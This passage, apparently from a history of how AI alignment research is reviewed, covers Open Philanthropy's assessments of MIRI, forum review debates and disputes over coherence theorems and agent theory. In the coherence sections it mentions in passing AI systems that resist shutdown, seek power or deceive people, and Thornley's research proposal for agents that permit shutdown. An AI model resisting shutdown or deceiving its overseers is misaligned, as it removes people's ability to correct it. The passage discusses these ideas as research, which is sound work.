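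MIRI had also warned beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. Soares gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of a good outside review, the delayed-feedback paper 8%, and Fallenstein and Kumar's paper 10%. Fallenstein and Kumar had said almost nothing about AI safety, but their paper did get a good review. Outsiders could evidently admire MIRI's mathematics.

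Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a different defence, also before the reviews. He expected the techniques that eventually mattered to have very simple cores, which a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would dismiss, thinking "Oh I could have thought of that". If he was right, Open Philanthropy was mistaken to ask reviewers how hard a result would be to reproduce. This is a fair objection to measuring value by difficulty, but reviewers would react the same way to a shallow result, and Yudkowsky's argument gives them little help in telling a shallow result from an important one.

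The reviews affected the size of the grant more than the decision to make one. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of giving AI the right values, and to compensate its staff for the time they had spent on the review. It was also unsure of its technical verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to give one, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

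### Dewey's assessment and the 2017 renewal

Dewey had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In 2017 he published a personal assessment of the part called highly reliable agent design, which covered all five results that MIRI had submitted. He understood the aim of this research as a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, leaving efficiency aside. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, rank this research among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

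The best argument Dewey could find for this research was that designers should work out a satisfying account of good reasoning before they build advanced AI, because without one they will probably make many mistakes. According to this argument, even small mistakes could be catastrophic, since advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. The argument did not depend on any particular theorem. Dewey agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they had some description of what it was doing that gave them confidence in it.

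He doubted that MIRI's research would supply that description. He put the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, assuming the research matured and there was little other work on alignment. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised. His estimate fell to about 10% when he accounted for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

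Soares replied that MIRI did not choose its problems by matching each one to a particular disaster. He said it studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to deal with it. He expected a better understanding of such reasoning to help prevent many kinds of failure. This is a coherent reason to do basic research, but it makes relevance harder to referee, because a reviewer cannot check whether a given theorem would prevent a given failure.

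Dewey also treated the 2016 reviews as evidence, because he would have expected more AI researchers to recognise MIRI's work if it were good basic science. He thought MIRI's position outside universities and its unfamiliar way of writing explained some of academics' lack of interest, but not enough. The reviewers had generally summarised the papers accurately, and some had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's work, which he would not have expected from people reacting mainly to style.

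He also gave the best counterexample to his own argument, which was MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. He was fairly sure this work was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he put down to social dynamics and poor communication. He treated the rest of the programme differently because he knew of no AI researchers who supported it in the way that a handful of philosophers, after serious evaluation, supported the decision theory.

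Later that year, Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had previously found nobody so well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It gave the review as a main reason for renewing its support sooner than planned, with $3.75 million over three years. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

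Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. A journal would not normally accept a paper that one referee loved and most of the others did not, and a funder that consults enough people will probably find an enthusiast. But Open Philanthropy claimed only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. One highly qualified expert's enthusiasm is better evidence for that than for the claim that the research is probably valuable.

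### The 2020 dispute over an alignment review

After the first LessWrong Review ended in early 2020, one of its organisers suggested a separate review for alignment. Researchers disagreed about what counted as progress, the organiser wrote, and even people with the same approach did not always know which results their colleagues found meaningful. The organiser feared that voters would rank alignment work by prestige, as they seemed to have done with some posts in the main Review, and that the consequences would be more serious. They therefore leaned towards a survey with qualitative questions and no ranked list. Prizes could wait a decade or more, as Nobel Prizes often do. They described four ways to organise it:

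1. The Alignment Forum could review only its own posts. This was the least risky choice, but it would miss any important progress made elsewhere.
2. A new body could collect opinions from across the field, including from researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley.
3. The Forum could host a review of the whole field and persuade researchers from all of these places to take part. The organiser liked this option best, because a short survey would give a voice to people who dislike arguing on the internet.
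4. The Forum could review the whole field by its own standards, without seeking anyone else's agreement.

A researcher at CHAI opposed any plan in which the Forum would judge outside work by standards that the people doing it did not accept. They divided the field, crudely by their own admission, into a camp close to MIRI and the rationality community, and everyone else. The researcher thought both camps were doing plausibly useful work, but that neither expected the other's work to be useful or understood why it might be. One camp's ratings of the other would therefore be weak evidence of which work was useful. The researcher compared the plan to having biologists decide which physics papers to publish.

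They also disputed that the Forum represented a broad consensus. By their count, only two people at CHAI really belonged to it, along with one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI's safety team, which probably had more than ten members. In an earlier discussion, someone who had written a series of posts on how AI might learn human values gave an example of the Forum's leanings. The third chapter presented the view the author most wanted to convey, but it received fewer upvotes than the second, which the author had written partly to win over readers with a MIRI-like outlook. Long series tend to lose readers as they go on, which might explain some of the difference, but not why certain posts in the first chapter, on the difficulty of specifying what people want, also did worse than the rest of that chapter.

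Another commenter found the objection very strange. The commenter saw no reason why people who shared MIRI's outlook shouldn't point one another to a DeepMind paper if they thought it contained valuable insights. The commenter argued that any public statement can mislead newcomers, and that the remedy is to present counterarguments and let people judge for themselves. The commenter also asked how the CHAI researcher could be so sure that the other camp was wrong if the researcher could not persuade its members.

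The researcher replied that they could present counterarguments, and sometimes had, but that this took a long time. They asked in turn why the commenter had not convinced *them*. The researcher said that people tend to stick with the first outlook they adopt, and that a newcomer who sees 50 experts on one side and one on the other should usually side with the 50, even if the lone expert's argument seems better. A formal review would also reach more people than a comment and carry more authority, especially since nobody else was publicly evaluating work from CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind by the standards of AI safety.

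By the end, the disagreement was narrower than it had first seemed. The researcher said it was "mostly fine and good" for one camp to list papers it valued from the other, although they did not expect this to happen much. They mainly objected to rankings and reviews. The organiser accepted many of the concerns but thought it healthy for institutions to evaluate work by standards its authors had not chosen, as charity evaluators do.

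The 2016 reviews support the CHAI researcher's doubts about judging relevance. The advisers knew MIRI's arguments well and still disagreed with MIRI about what advanced AI would be like, so their low ratings partly reflected that disagreement. But an outsider with no stake in the agenda had found real problems in a proof. The researcher's argument is therefore a strong one against ranking work by usefulness, but a much weaker one against asking someone from another camp to check the details. The next LessWrong Review kept alignment posts on the same ballot as everything else.

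### Three volunteer referees

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review individual posts in depth, without ranking them. Shimi admitted that he did not know how to write a good review of a technical post on the Alignment Forum. Like many researchers, he usually commented on posts close to his own work, or used them as a starting point for his own ideas. The three planned to review a variety of posts, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and use what they learned to write guidelines for an official review process. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project but did not run it.

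For the first two reviews, the three asked people which work to review. They then invited public suggestions, because their own choices would favour subjects they already knew. They asked for a reason with each suggestion and would consider almost any research published on the Forum, including forecasts and posts about particular risks, but not podcast transcripts or links to surveys.

Many of the suggestions came from authors who wanted help with their own posts. One believed they had found a flaw in a widely cited argument and wanted a third opinion. The same author recommended reviewing the posts with the most karma, arguing that it was especially important to find mistakes in work that many readers admired. Another had co-written a post arguing that quantum computing would not be much use for alignment, and wanted to know why readers had come away thinking it argued the opposite. A third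 author offered several posts that they were confident about and challenged reviewers to refute them. This author wanted reviewers to look beyond the proofs, and would accept "this seems true but not useful" as a valid objection.

Inviting suggestions in this way could bring attention to posts that voters had overlooked, but it was less likely to reach authors who preferred to avoid scrutiny. One reader worried that public reviews would upset some authors and discourage them from writing, and pointed out that academic reviews are usually private for good reasons. Shimi thought that anyone who published on an open research forum would value a thoughtful review, but he agreed that the reviewers should at least notify authors first.

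Research agendas posed a more basic problem. When one author suggested theirs, Shimi said the team wanted to go through the various agendas but was unsure how relevant a review of such a post would be, since what a referee could review was surely the underlying research. For agent foundations, reviewing only the research would leave out much of what people were arguing about. MIRI's critics at Open Philanthropy had granted that some of its theorems were impressive, but they mainly doubted the reasons for wanting those theorems at all.

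The trial did not become the official process its founders had hoped for. Two years later, the LessWrong team was again asking how an alignment review should work.

### The 2023 call for reviews

In early 2023 a member of the LessWrong team asked readers to review alignment posts in that winter's LessWrong Review, as a pilot for a proper review of the field. The team member wrote that many people wanted more reviewing, and named some researchers who had discussed the idea. One of those researchers replied that they were not optimistic. They had often complained that alignment work was confused or asserted things without arguing for them, but reviewers could fix this only by reasoning better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. The researcher expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a piece of work was worth doing at all, when comments on the details would be more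 useful.

One commenter proposed splitting each review into two parts, one on the work's importance and the other on its methods and details. Open Philanthropy had divided the questions similarly in 2016, but under this proposal the same person would answer both sets. The commenter thought that forum discussions already contained plenty of the first kind of criticism and little of the second, but wondered whether a specialist in agent foundations would be much good at criticising the details of a paper on interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained models.

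The researcher shared that worry and predicted that reviewers would not engage well with details if the organisers simply extended the LessWrong Review to alignment. Comments on the two sites rarely engaged well with details, and the typical commenter did not know enough machine learning to judge those of a technical paper. Another participant objected that reviewers need not be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. The researcher accepted the point but did not change their prediction.

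This was a prediction, and the 2016 reviews give some support to both sides. The reviewer who found the gaps in the delayed-feedback proof had failed to see how strongly the paper's counterexample counted against the standard method. The reviewer made different mistakes from the authors and was still useful to them. But the reviewer was also an expert in the subject, and an open call for reviews does not guarantee that an expert will answer.

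The team member thought the researcher's pessimism was self-defeating, because people who thought they could reason better than the authors could write the reviews themselves. The researcher replied that they had written several technical reviews in the previous six months, but guessed that these were of little value to anyone except the authors. The researcher said the work they were most optimistic about usually appeared in papers, and they already sent the authors private comments. Making those comments public would take perhaps ten times the effort, since they would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold themselves to a higher standard. Another commenter was already considering a journal that would pay reviewers for that effort.

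## Public critiques of agency theory, 2018 to 2024

Some researchers criticised theoretical work in public. The longest-running dispute was about a widely used argument for why advanced AI would be dangerous.

### Sure losses and expected utility

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. It now has what it started with, minus three cents. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy would have been better in at least one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

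An expected-utility maximiser can't fall into this trap. It gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In his 2019 LessWrong post *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky wrote that a "large family of coherence theorems" connects avoiding self-defeating behaviour with having consistent preferences of this kind. He allowed that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but suggested that a powerful machine will look coherent to people if they cannot see it harming its own interests.

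Writers on AI risk often expected a maximiser to pursue its goals relentlessly, gather resources and resist being switched off. If mathematics showed that any sufficiently capable agent must be a maximiser, it seemed to follow that capable AI would be dangerous almost regardless of what its designers did.

### Shah's robot

Rohin Shah disputed the last step in 2018, in the post that reached the top 15 of the first LessWrong Review. He started from an agent's entire policy, meaning the action *a* it would take after any history *h* of observations and actions. He then defined a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility for such a function, and nobody can exploit it.

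If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that an AI maximises one does not help us predict what it will do. Knowing this is more informative if the utility function may depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, because then an agent cannot value going round in circles for its own sake. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would take that form.

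In a later comment he gave a more intuitive version, set in a world without chance where an AI can predict everything. Most of the usual axioms of expected utility are about gambles, so they become irrelevant there, leaving little except the requirement that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He wrote that it would be strange if that requirement alone implied that AI will kill everyone.

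Shah thought people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals. He argued that this prediction depends on facts about people and how they build things, which a theorem about consistent preferences can't replace.

A reader who had co-written an earlier paper containing the same construction found a small technical problem. The reader pointed out that the agent's utility must drop to zero permanently after its first departure from the policy. Otherwise the agent might depart once to avoid a state that ends the process, then collect more utility afterwards. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed a process that never ends, in which case either version works. Another comment recommended a work of philosophy that already contained nearly all of the post's technical content.

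Few people disputed the mathematics, but they disagreed about whether anyone had made the claim it refuted. A reviewer in the first LessWrong Review thought Yudkowsky had meant only that *if* an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. The reviewer also thought the standard theorems made assumptions too weak for studying goal-directed behaviour, and that finding better ones would be worthwhile research. Shah replied that he no longer wanted to avoid goal-directed AI altogether, if he ever had. He had become more confident that training by trial and error could produce powerful AI, and thought this made goal-directed systems more likely. His own review said that readers were taking Yudkowsky to make the stronger claim, whatever he had intended. Shah was "somewhat sad" that his post still seemed important a year later.

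*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defended the weaker conclusion that coherence pushes AI systems towards pursuing goals. One reader objected that a stronger argument for coherence would not solve the main problem. Shah had shown that the simplest account of maximising utility applies to every agent, so it could not explain what was distinctive or worrying about agents with goals.

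Years later, a defender of the original argument said that Shah had missed how it worked. The defender argued that people train AI systems in environments that grade results, and that such training would eliminate a preference for paying to go round in circles. Another commenter thought this was a good argument, but said it supplied what Shah had found missing, a reason to think the AI cares about outcomes. In the commenter's view, the coherence argument had always needed that premise, and Yudkowsky's writings tended to assume it. By this point the two sides nearly agreed on what training would probably produce, but they still disagreed about whether the original argument had left something out.

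### Thornley's missing theorems

Shah had accepted that an agent who departs from expected-utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, denied even this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), written during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He looked up the theorems that people cited for the claim and did not find it in any of them.

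The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It states that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility calculation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, a gamble that might yield X is better than the same gamble with Y in its place.
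- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem is not about losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they place no limits on what an agent may prefer. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

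Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, which had overlooked completeness, and quoted 14 papers, posts and comments that repeated some version of the claim, including Shah's critique and Grace's reply. People had therefore argued for several years about what followed from the supposed theorems while largely failing to check the theorems themselves. Yudkowsky's way of defending the idea probably did not encourage them to check. In a published conversation with Richard Ngo, he said that understanding utility as he did would require homework exercises that he did not know how to prescribe.

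An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, though it sounds harmless because an agent offered two things has to do something. An agent with preferential gaps has incomplete preferences, which no expected-utility calculation can represent.

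The usual argument against gaps is another money pump. Let A be the egg, A− a slightly worse version of the egg, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It first chooses between keeping A and moving to a second choice, where it can take B or A−. Its preferences permit it to move on and then to take A−. If it does both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

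Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never takes an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent can't take A−, so it takes B. The rule only settles a choice between B and A−, where the agent had no preference.

He also proved that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which choices are coming, can plan ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent gave up A for a choice between B and C, and the rule now forbids B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B, and therefore also worse than A. But an agent that planned ahead would have seen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

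The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a more elaborate money pump in 2022, designed so that an agent's preferences would force it into a loss. The argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still obtain, not on what it has already turned down. Thornley's rule violates that assumption. Gustafsson was asking what rationality requires, whereas the AI argument depends on a prediction about what advanced systems will do, and Thornley saw no reason why such systems could not remember their past choices.

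### The replies to Thornley

Much of the discussion was about the title of Thornley's post, which even some readers who liked the substance found needlessly provocative. One critic compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because real elections do not always satisfy their assumptions. Several people thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was obviously a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that he was using "coherence theorem" as the literature did, and that people could call the theorems whatever they liked as long as they stopped claiming that any of them ruled out every agent except a maximiser.

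Another critic tried to supply the missing theorem, arguing that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, and the agent will have no reason to object. But this ignores Thornley's rule, which gives the agent a reason to refuse the last swap. The critic then asked for a concrete example of an agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and Thornley described the agent with the gap between A and B. The critic wanted to see what that agent would do. A third person asked more than once how it was dominated, but got no direct answer. Thornley had the stronger argument on the narrow question of what the cited theorems prove.

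Other readers suspected that an agent following the rule would look to an observer as if it had complete preferences. Thornley gave a test to distinguish the two. An agent might trade A for B, trade B back for A, and then refuse to trade A for a slightly improved B. If its preferences were complete, the first two trades would mean it was indifferent between A and B, so it should accept the improved B. An agent with a gap in its preferences between A and B can refuse the last trade without breaking the rule.

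Readers also found real faults. One reader described an agent that turns down X for a gamble that looks better, but the gamble goes badly. Someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of X, which is still better than what it has. The rule as first written makes the agent refuse, which is absurd. Thornley agreed and amended the rule to apply only if the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning down X.

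A longer exchange dealt with transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to trade up to B and another penny to trade up to A. Thornley replied that an agent that foresaw these trades would take A immediately. His questioner changed the example so that taking A at the start cost a penny. The agent would still take A, and so would pay to avoid having more options. Thornley called this behaviour irrational, though it was not dominated.

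He also said he had become less convinced that it was reasonable to assume an AI knows its future trades. If the AI doesn't know them, the money pump works, and there may be good reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences after all. The concession also affects the argument about completeness, because his proof that the rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences relies on the same assumption.

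The questioner then conjectured a weaker theorem, that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked one utility function at random from a set at the start and followed it throughout. Thornley found a published result that roughly matched the conjecture.

One critic had challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and he replied that he was working on it. In February 2024 he posted a proposal to use such preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down. An agent whose preferences were incomplete in the right way would not give up anything to make its shutdown more or less likely. MIRI had tried and failed to design such an agent in 2015. In Thornley's view, it failed because it considered only agents with complete preferences, which it thought coherence arguments required. If he is right,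 a mistake about what some theorems prove kept researchers from pursuing this approach for years. He and some collaborators later began experiments in a simple setting.

A reviewer in the LessWrong Review of 2023's posts thought Thornley had attacked a weak version of the case for expected utility. In the reviewer's view, the real support for expected utility comes from whole theories, not from any single theorem. The reviewer also wanted to discuss the shutdown proposal directly but had not yet read it. Thornley replied that the weak version had long been prominent on LessWrong.

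johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, took a more constructive approach. John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell set out to prove a small theorem of the disputed kind and use it to clear up common confusions. In their setting the world contains no chance, and the agent cares about the state of the world at some final time. Its action depends only on the time and the current state. These restrictions leave no room for Shah's construction, which needs utilities that depend on the whole history. They also exclude Thornley's rule unless the state of the world includes a record of what the agent has turned down. Stating the assumptions this openly makes it much easier to see what each side would have to reject.

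Karma did not settle the dispute. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists Yudkowsky's essay and Thornley's attack on it with the same score, 158.

### "Realism about rationality"

Richard Ngo's "Realism about rationality", posted in September 2018, gave critics much less to check than Thornley's argument, where they could look up a theorem or test his rule on an example. Ngo described the post as an attempt to "vaguely gesture at vague intuitions". In it, he traced his doubts about the value of agent foundations to a mindset that he thought was common among people who liked such research.

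The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* gives Ngo's definition of this mindset, in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is exactly mass times velocity throughout classical mechanics. Evolutionary fitness is also a real and useful idea, but it depends on an organism and its surroundings in ways no comparably simple formula captures. If intelligence resembles momentum, a mathematical theory of ideal agents could reveal a great deal about any advanced AI, but if it resembles fitness, a correct theory might still explain little about the systems people build.

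One defender of agent theory suggested in the comments that intelligent agents differ in their goals, in the environments they suit, and in arbitrary flaws too mild to stop them behaving intelligently. A general theory could then exist despite these differences. Ngo found this somewhat persuasive but thought it restated the disagreement. He said that most human reasoning is unlike mathematics, because people draw links between vague concepts and notice useful patterns, and that nobody was close to formalising how they do it.

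Critics said more about the post during the first LessWrong Review, in which one voter spent almost an entire voting budget against it. One reviewer, who valued MIRI's research, had barely engaged with the idea when it appeared, beyond leaving a mildly critical comment, and was surprised that this had become the most upvoted comment under the post. The reviewer's main complaint was that "realism" had no clear meaning. People valued the post because it seemed to identify the belief on which support for MIRI's work depended, but the reviewer suspected that giving up that belief would hardly change their own opinion of the work. Another reviewer, who had already debated Ngo, made a positive case by asking what kinds of subject turn out to have clean theories, starting with mathematics and fundamental physics.

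Ngo accepted some of this criticism. In 2020 he added a note saying that a later comment expressed his point better than the original post. He now wrote that the disagreement was about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can tell us about the AI systems people are worried about. On this view, a researcher can believe in a neat theory of ideal reasoning and still doubt that it will describe the first dangerous AI. This version is clearer than the comparison with momentum, and it avoids the word the reviewer had objected to.

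Ngo later said that he had changed his mind dramatically over several years and now held something very close to the view he had criticised, though he would have to reread the post to be sure how close. He even thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind does not refute the post, since he may have been right the first time, but someone who read it only in 2018 would not know that he no longer held its position.

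The debate also changed how people talked about agent foundations. The wiki page has "something like" in its title because people could not agree on what the dispute was about. According to the page, the subject comes up in discussions of MIRI's research. Ngo had named a source of doubt that earlier reviewers had struggled to describe. In his 2017 assessment for Open Philanthropy, for instance, Daniel Dewey doubted that axioms for ideal reasoning would help anyone fix a real system, but he did not say what intelligence would have to be like for them to help.

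### Reconstructing natural abstractions

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined an entire research programme, Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth thinks that many different minds, including AI systems, will come to use much the same high-level concepts because of how information is arranged in the world. The molecules in a gas move in complicated ways, for example, but almost nothing about their motion affects anything far away except a short summary, such as the temperature and pressure. If AI systems also settle on such summaries, people might be able to find human concepts inside them.

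Wentworth had developed the programme over many posts, often with informal proofs. Chan, Lang and Jenner first separated its claims into groups, including one about minds, that different minds learn similar abstractions, and one about mathematics, that these abstractions consist of information present redundantly in many places. They then stated several of Wentworth's results formally and proved them. Before publishing, they discussed their interpretation with him and sent him a draft, and he replied in the comments.

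One of the results was the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which a message passes along a line of players. Suppose each variable in a chain depends on earlier ones only through the variable just before it. The amount of information about the first variable then can't increase from one link to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Far enough along the chain, the links pass on the remaining information almost perfectly. This is supposed to explain why distant parts of the world share only a few summaries.

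The proof is sound, but the theorem describes an infinite chain. In any real system the chain is finite and information may still be disappearing, and the theorem gives no rate for this loss. Chan, Lang and Jenner considered the lack of results about approximation an important gap, since nearly all the abstractions people use are approximate. They also found that the theorems did not support several of the programme's main claims. For example, a result about which information survives over a distance does not show that a mind will learn to use it. They thought the programme needed more precise definitions, more experiments, more engagement with existing academic work and a clearer account of how it would help with alignment.

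In December 2023 Wentworth and Lorell published a new mathematical treatment based on "natural latents". A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the dependence between the parts of a system and can still be estimated if one part is missing. The average speed of a gas's molecules roughly fits this description, since leaving out a few molecules hardly changes the estimate. Their theorems allow both conditions to hold only approximately and bound the resulting errors. This addresses the gap that Chan, Lang and Jenner had emphasised, but their critique may not have prompted the work, since Wentworth had been developing related ideas before it was published.

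### Critique threads and referee reports

Readers of these posts did some of the work of good referees. They found the missing condition in Shah's construction and the fault in Thornley's rule, and both authors replied publicly. But nobody had arranged for the right people to read the posts. The reader who corrected Shah happened to have co-written a paper containing the same construction, and an editor would have sought out such a person.

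An editor might also have sent the coherence argument to a decision theorist much earlier. Economists had been studying incomplete preferences since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann published a theory of utility without the completeness axiom. A commenter quoted that theory under Thornley's post. A specialist could have raised the problem as soon as someone claimed that avoiding losses was enough to make an agent a maximiser. Still, formal publication did not guarantee that the problem would be caught. Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", one of the works Thornley quoted, had appeared in the proceedings of an AI conference in 2008.

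Unlike referees, commenters cannot require authors to make changes. Thornley kept his title, and he and his critics spent many comments on whether it was fair. A referee would probably have told him to define "coherence theorem", which his title used, or change the title, and the discussion could then have concentrated on completeness.

Comment threads have an advantage over most referee reports because they stay open. Thornley was still answering objections more than a year after he posted, and anyone can read his concession about future trades. In a journal, the exchange would usually have stayed private. But no editor decides which objections to a forum post succeeded, so a newcomer to the coherence dispute has to read well over a hundred comments to learn that Thornley now defends a different rule from the one in his post.

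Chan, Lang and Jenner came closest to writing a referee report. Referees normally check proofs that the author has written out, but these three had to write out several of Wentworth's proofs themselves before they could say what his programme had established.

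## Surveys of research agendas, 2022 to 2025

Agenda surveys are written for readers such as donors deciding where to give and students deciding what to work on, who may want to compare dozens of research programmes and have no time to reconstruct the proofs behind each one. The surveys cover far more research than Chan, Lang and Jenner, who examined a single programme, but in far less detail.

### Larks's reviews for donors

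From 2016, a writer who posts as Larks reviewed each year's AI safety research to help donors choose between organisations. Larks compared this work to GiveWell's assessments of global health charities and to an analyst's advice to investors.

For the 2018 review, Larks read papers that each organisation had produced that year and compared them with its budget to estimate roughly what a donation had bought. To see how urgently an organisation needed money, Larks divided its cash and grants by the part of its next annual budget that nobody had yet promised to fund. This gives roughly the number of years it could keep going without new donors. Larks mostly ignored public outreach, partly because papers are easier to measure. Judging by past output favours established organisations, which Larks thought was right because a new group should raise its first money from people who know it well.

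AI safety had become more respectable and better funded, which had attracted weak papers, and Larks thought conventional peer review was "extremely bad at dealing with this issue". Most scientists ignore poor work, but Larks doubted that this was enough. Several times, Larks had heard a respected colleague argue persuasively that an admired piece of research was very bad, and had learned of the colleague's opinion only by chance. Still, Larks did not want to break this convention alone and mostly kept to it, so donors could not tell whether a paper had been left out of the review because Larks thought it was poor.

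Larks had been impressed by MIRI's research in the past. Of its 2018 posts, Larks found the "Embedded Agency" series very intuitive, but thought it contained little new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier, harder writing. Larks enjoyed "The Rocket Alignment Problem" but thought it might not convince outsiders, and found "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" a very accessible explanation of some results about logical induction. All three did well in the first LessWrong Review, and Larks's comments make it more likely that voters were rewarding good explanations of older results.

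In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results to itself unless it had a specific reason to release them. Larks found this "very awkward to deal with". Larks accepted that some research might be dangerous to publish, and did not want researchers to reveal it to win donations. But an organisation that publishes nothing may also have found nothing, or may just like believing that it has exciting secrets. If donors fund anyone who asks for their trust, they will attract charlatans. Larks suggested that a few large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it, but did not know whether MIRI had arranged this. The question mattered to donors because MIRI planned to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

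Larks's method compared output with budget, which was difficult for MIRI because it had hidden most of its output. Larks also worried that hiding the best work would make the whole field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it. Later surveys also relied on what researchers chose to make public, so they had the same difficulty assessing hidden work.

### Two surveys from 2022

In 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Their summary table listed the problem each project addressed, its approach and its size. For Truthful AI, the problem was deception, the approach was to create standards and datasets for testing whether models are truthful, and the size was about ten people.

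Another row appears to describe shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of separate influences on its behaviour. Its researchers hoped to find patterns in the values that people and trained AI systems end up with, and turn those patterns into quantitative rules. Larsen and Lifland counted four to six people working on it, who had started that spring. A newcomer could learn a group's aims from such a row, but not its chances of success.

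Readers complained that the survey left out academics. One pointed out that every academic they had in mind had more than 1,000 citations, and half had more than 10,000. Another thought each community wanted the other to change its habits, with forum readers asking for summaries of academic papers and academics asking forum writers to publish in journals. The survey's author made a fairly large edit in response. The omission probably made agency theory look better, because most of that work appeared on forums that the survey's readers already used.

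Larsen and Lifland listed Larks's reviews among the earlier overviews, along with *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, by Nate Soares of MIRI. Larsen and Lifland mainly explained what each group was trying to do, whereas Soares asked whether the plans dealt with what he considered the hard part, and concluded that various plans did not. Such an assessment can be much more useful than a description, but only to readers who agree about what the hard part is. Soares had led the institute best known for agency theory, so his standard was hardly neutral between agendas.

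The CHAI researcher objected to judging work by standards its authors do not accept. That objection is weaker against Soares than it was against an official ranking, because he signed his essay and spoke only for himself.

### The Shallow reviews and their template

A more systematic series began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. Gavin Leech, one of its authors, complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that it had no reliable way of retaining what it learned. People did not know what others were working on, what they had abandoned, or why. Larks's reviews had ended by then, and the new review was not mainly meant to direct donations. It covered every agenda that Leech and his co-author had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. They expected more than ten false claims to remain in the text and asked readers to point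 them out.

Each entry has a short summary and a theory of change, which is the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to make AI safer. It also names some of the people involved, estimates how many work on the agenda full time, and lists the year's outputs, any critiques and the funders. From 2024 the authors added guesses about three other things:

- The broad approach, such as engineering or mathematics and philosophy.
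- The "orthodox problems" the agenda would help with if it succeeded, taken from a list of 13 by the researcher known as davidad.
- The target case, meaning how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. In the optimistic case, for example, dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and deceive people without needing practice.

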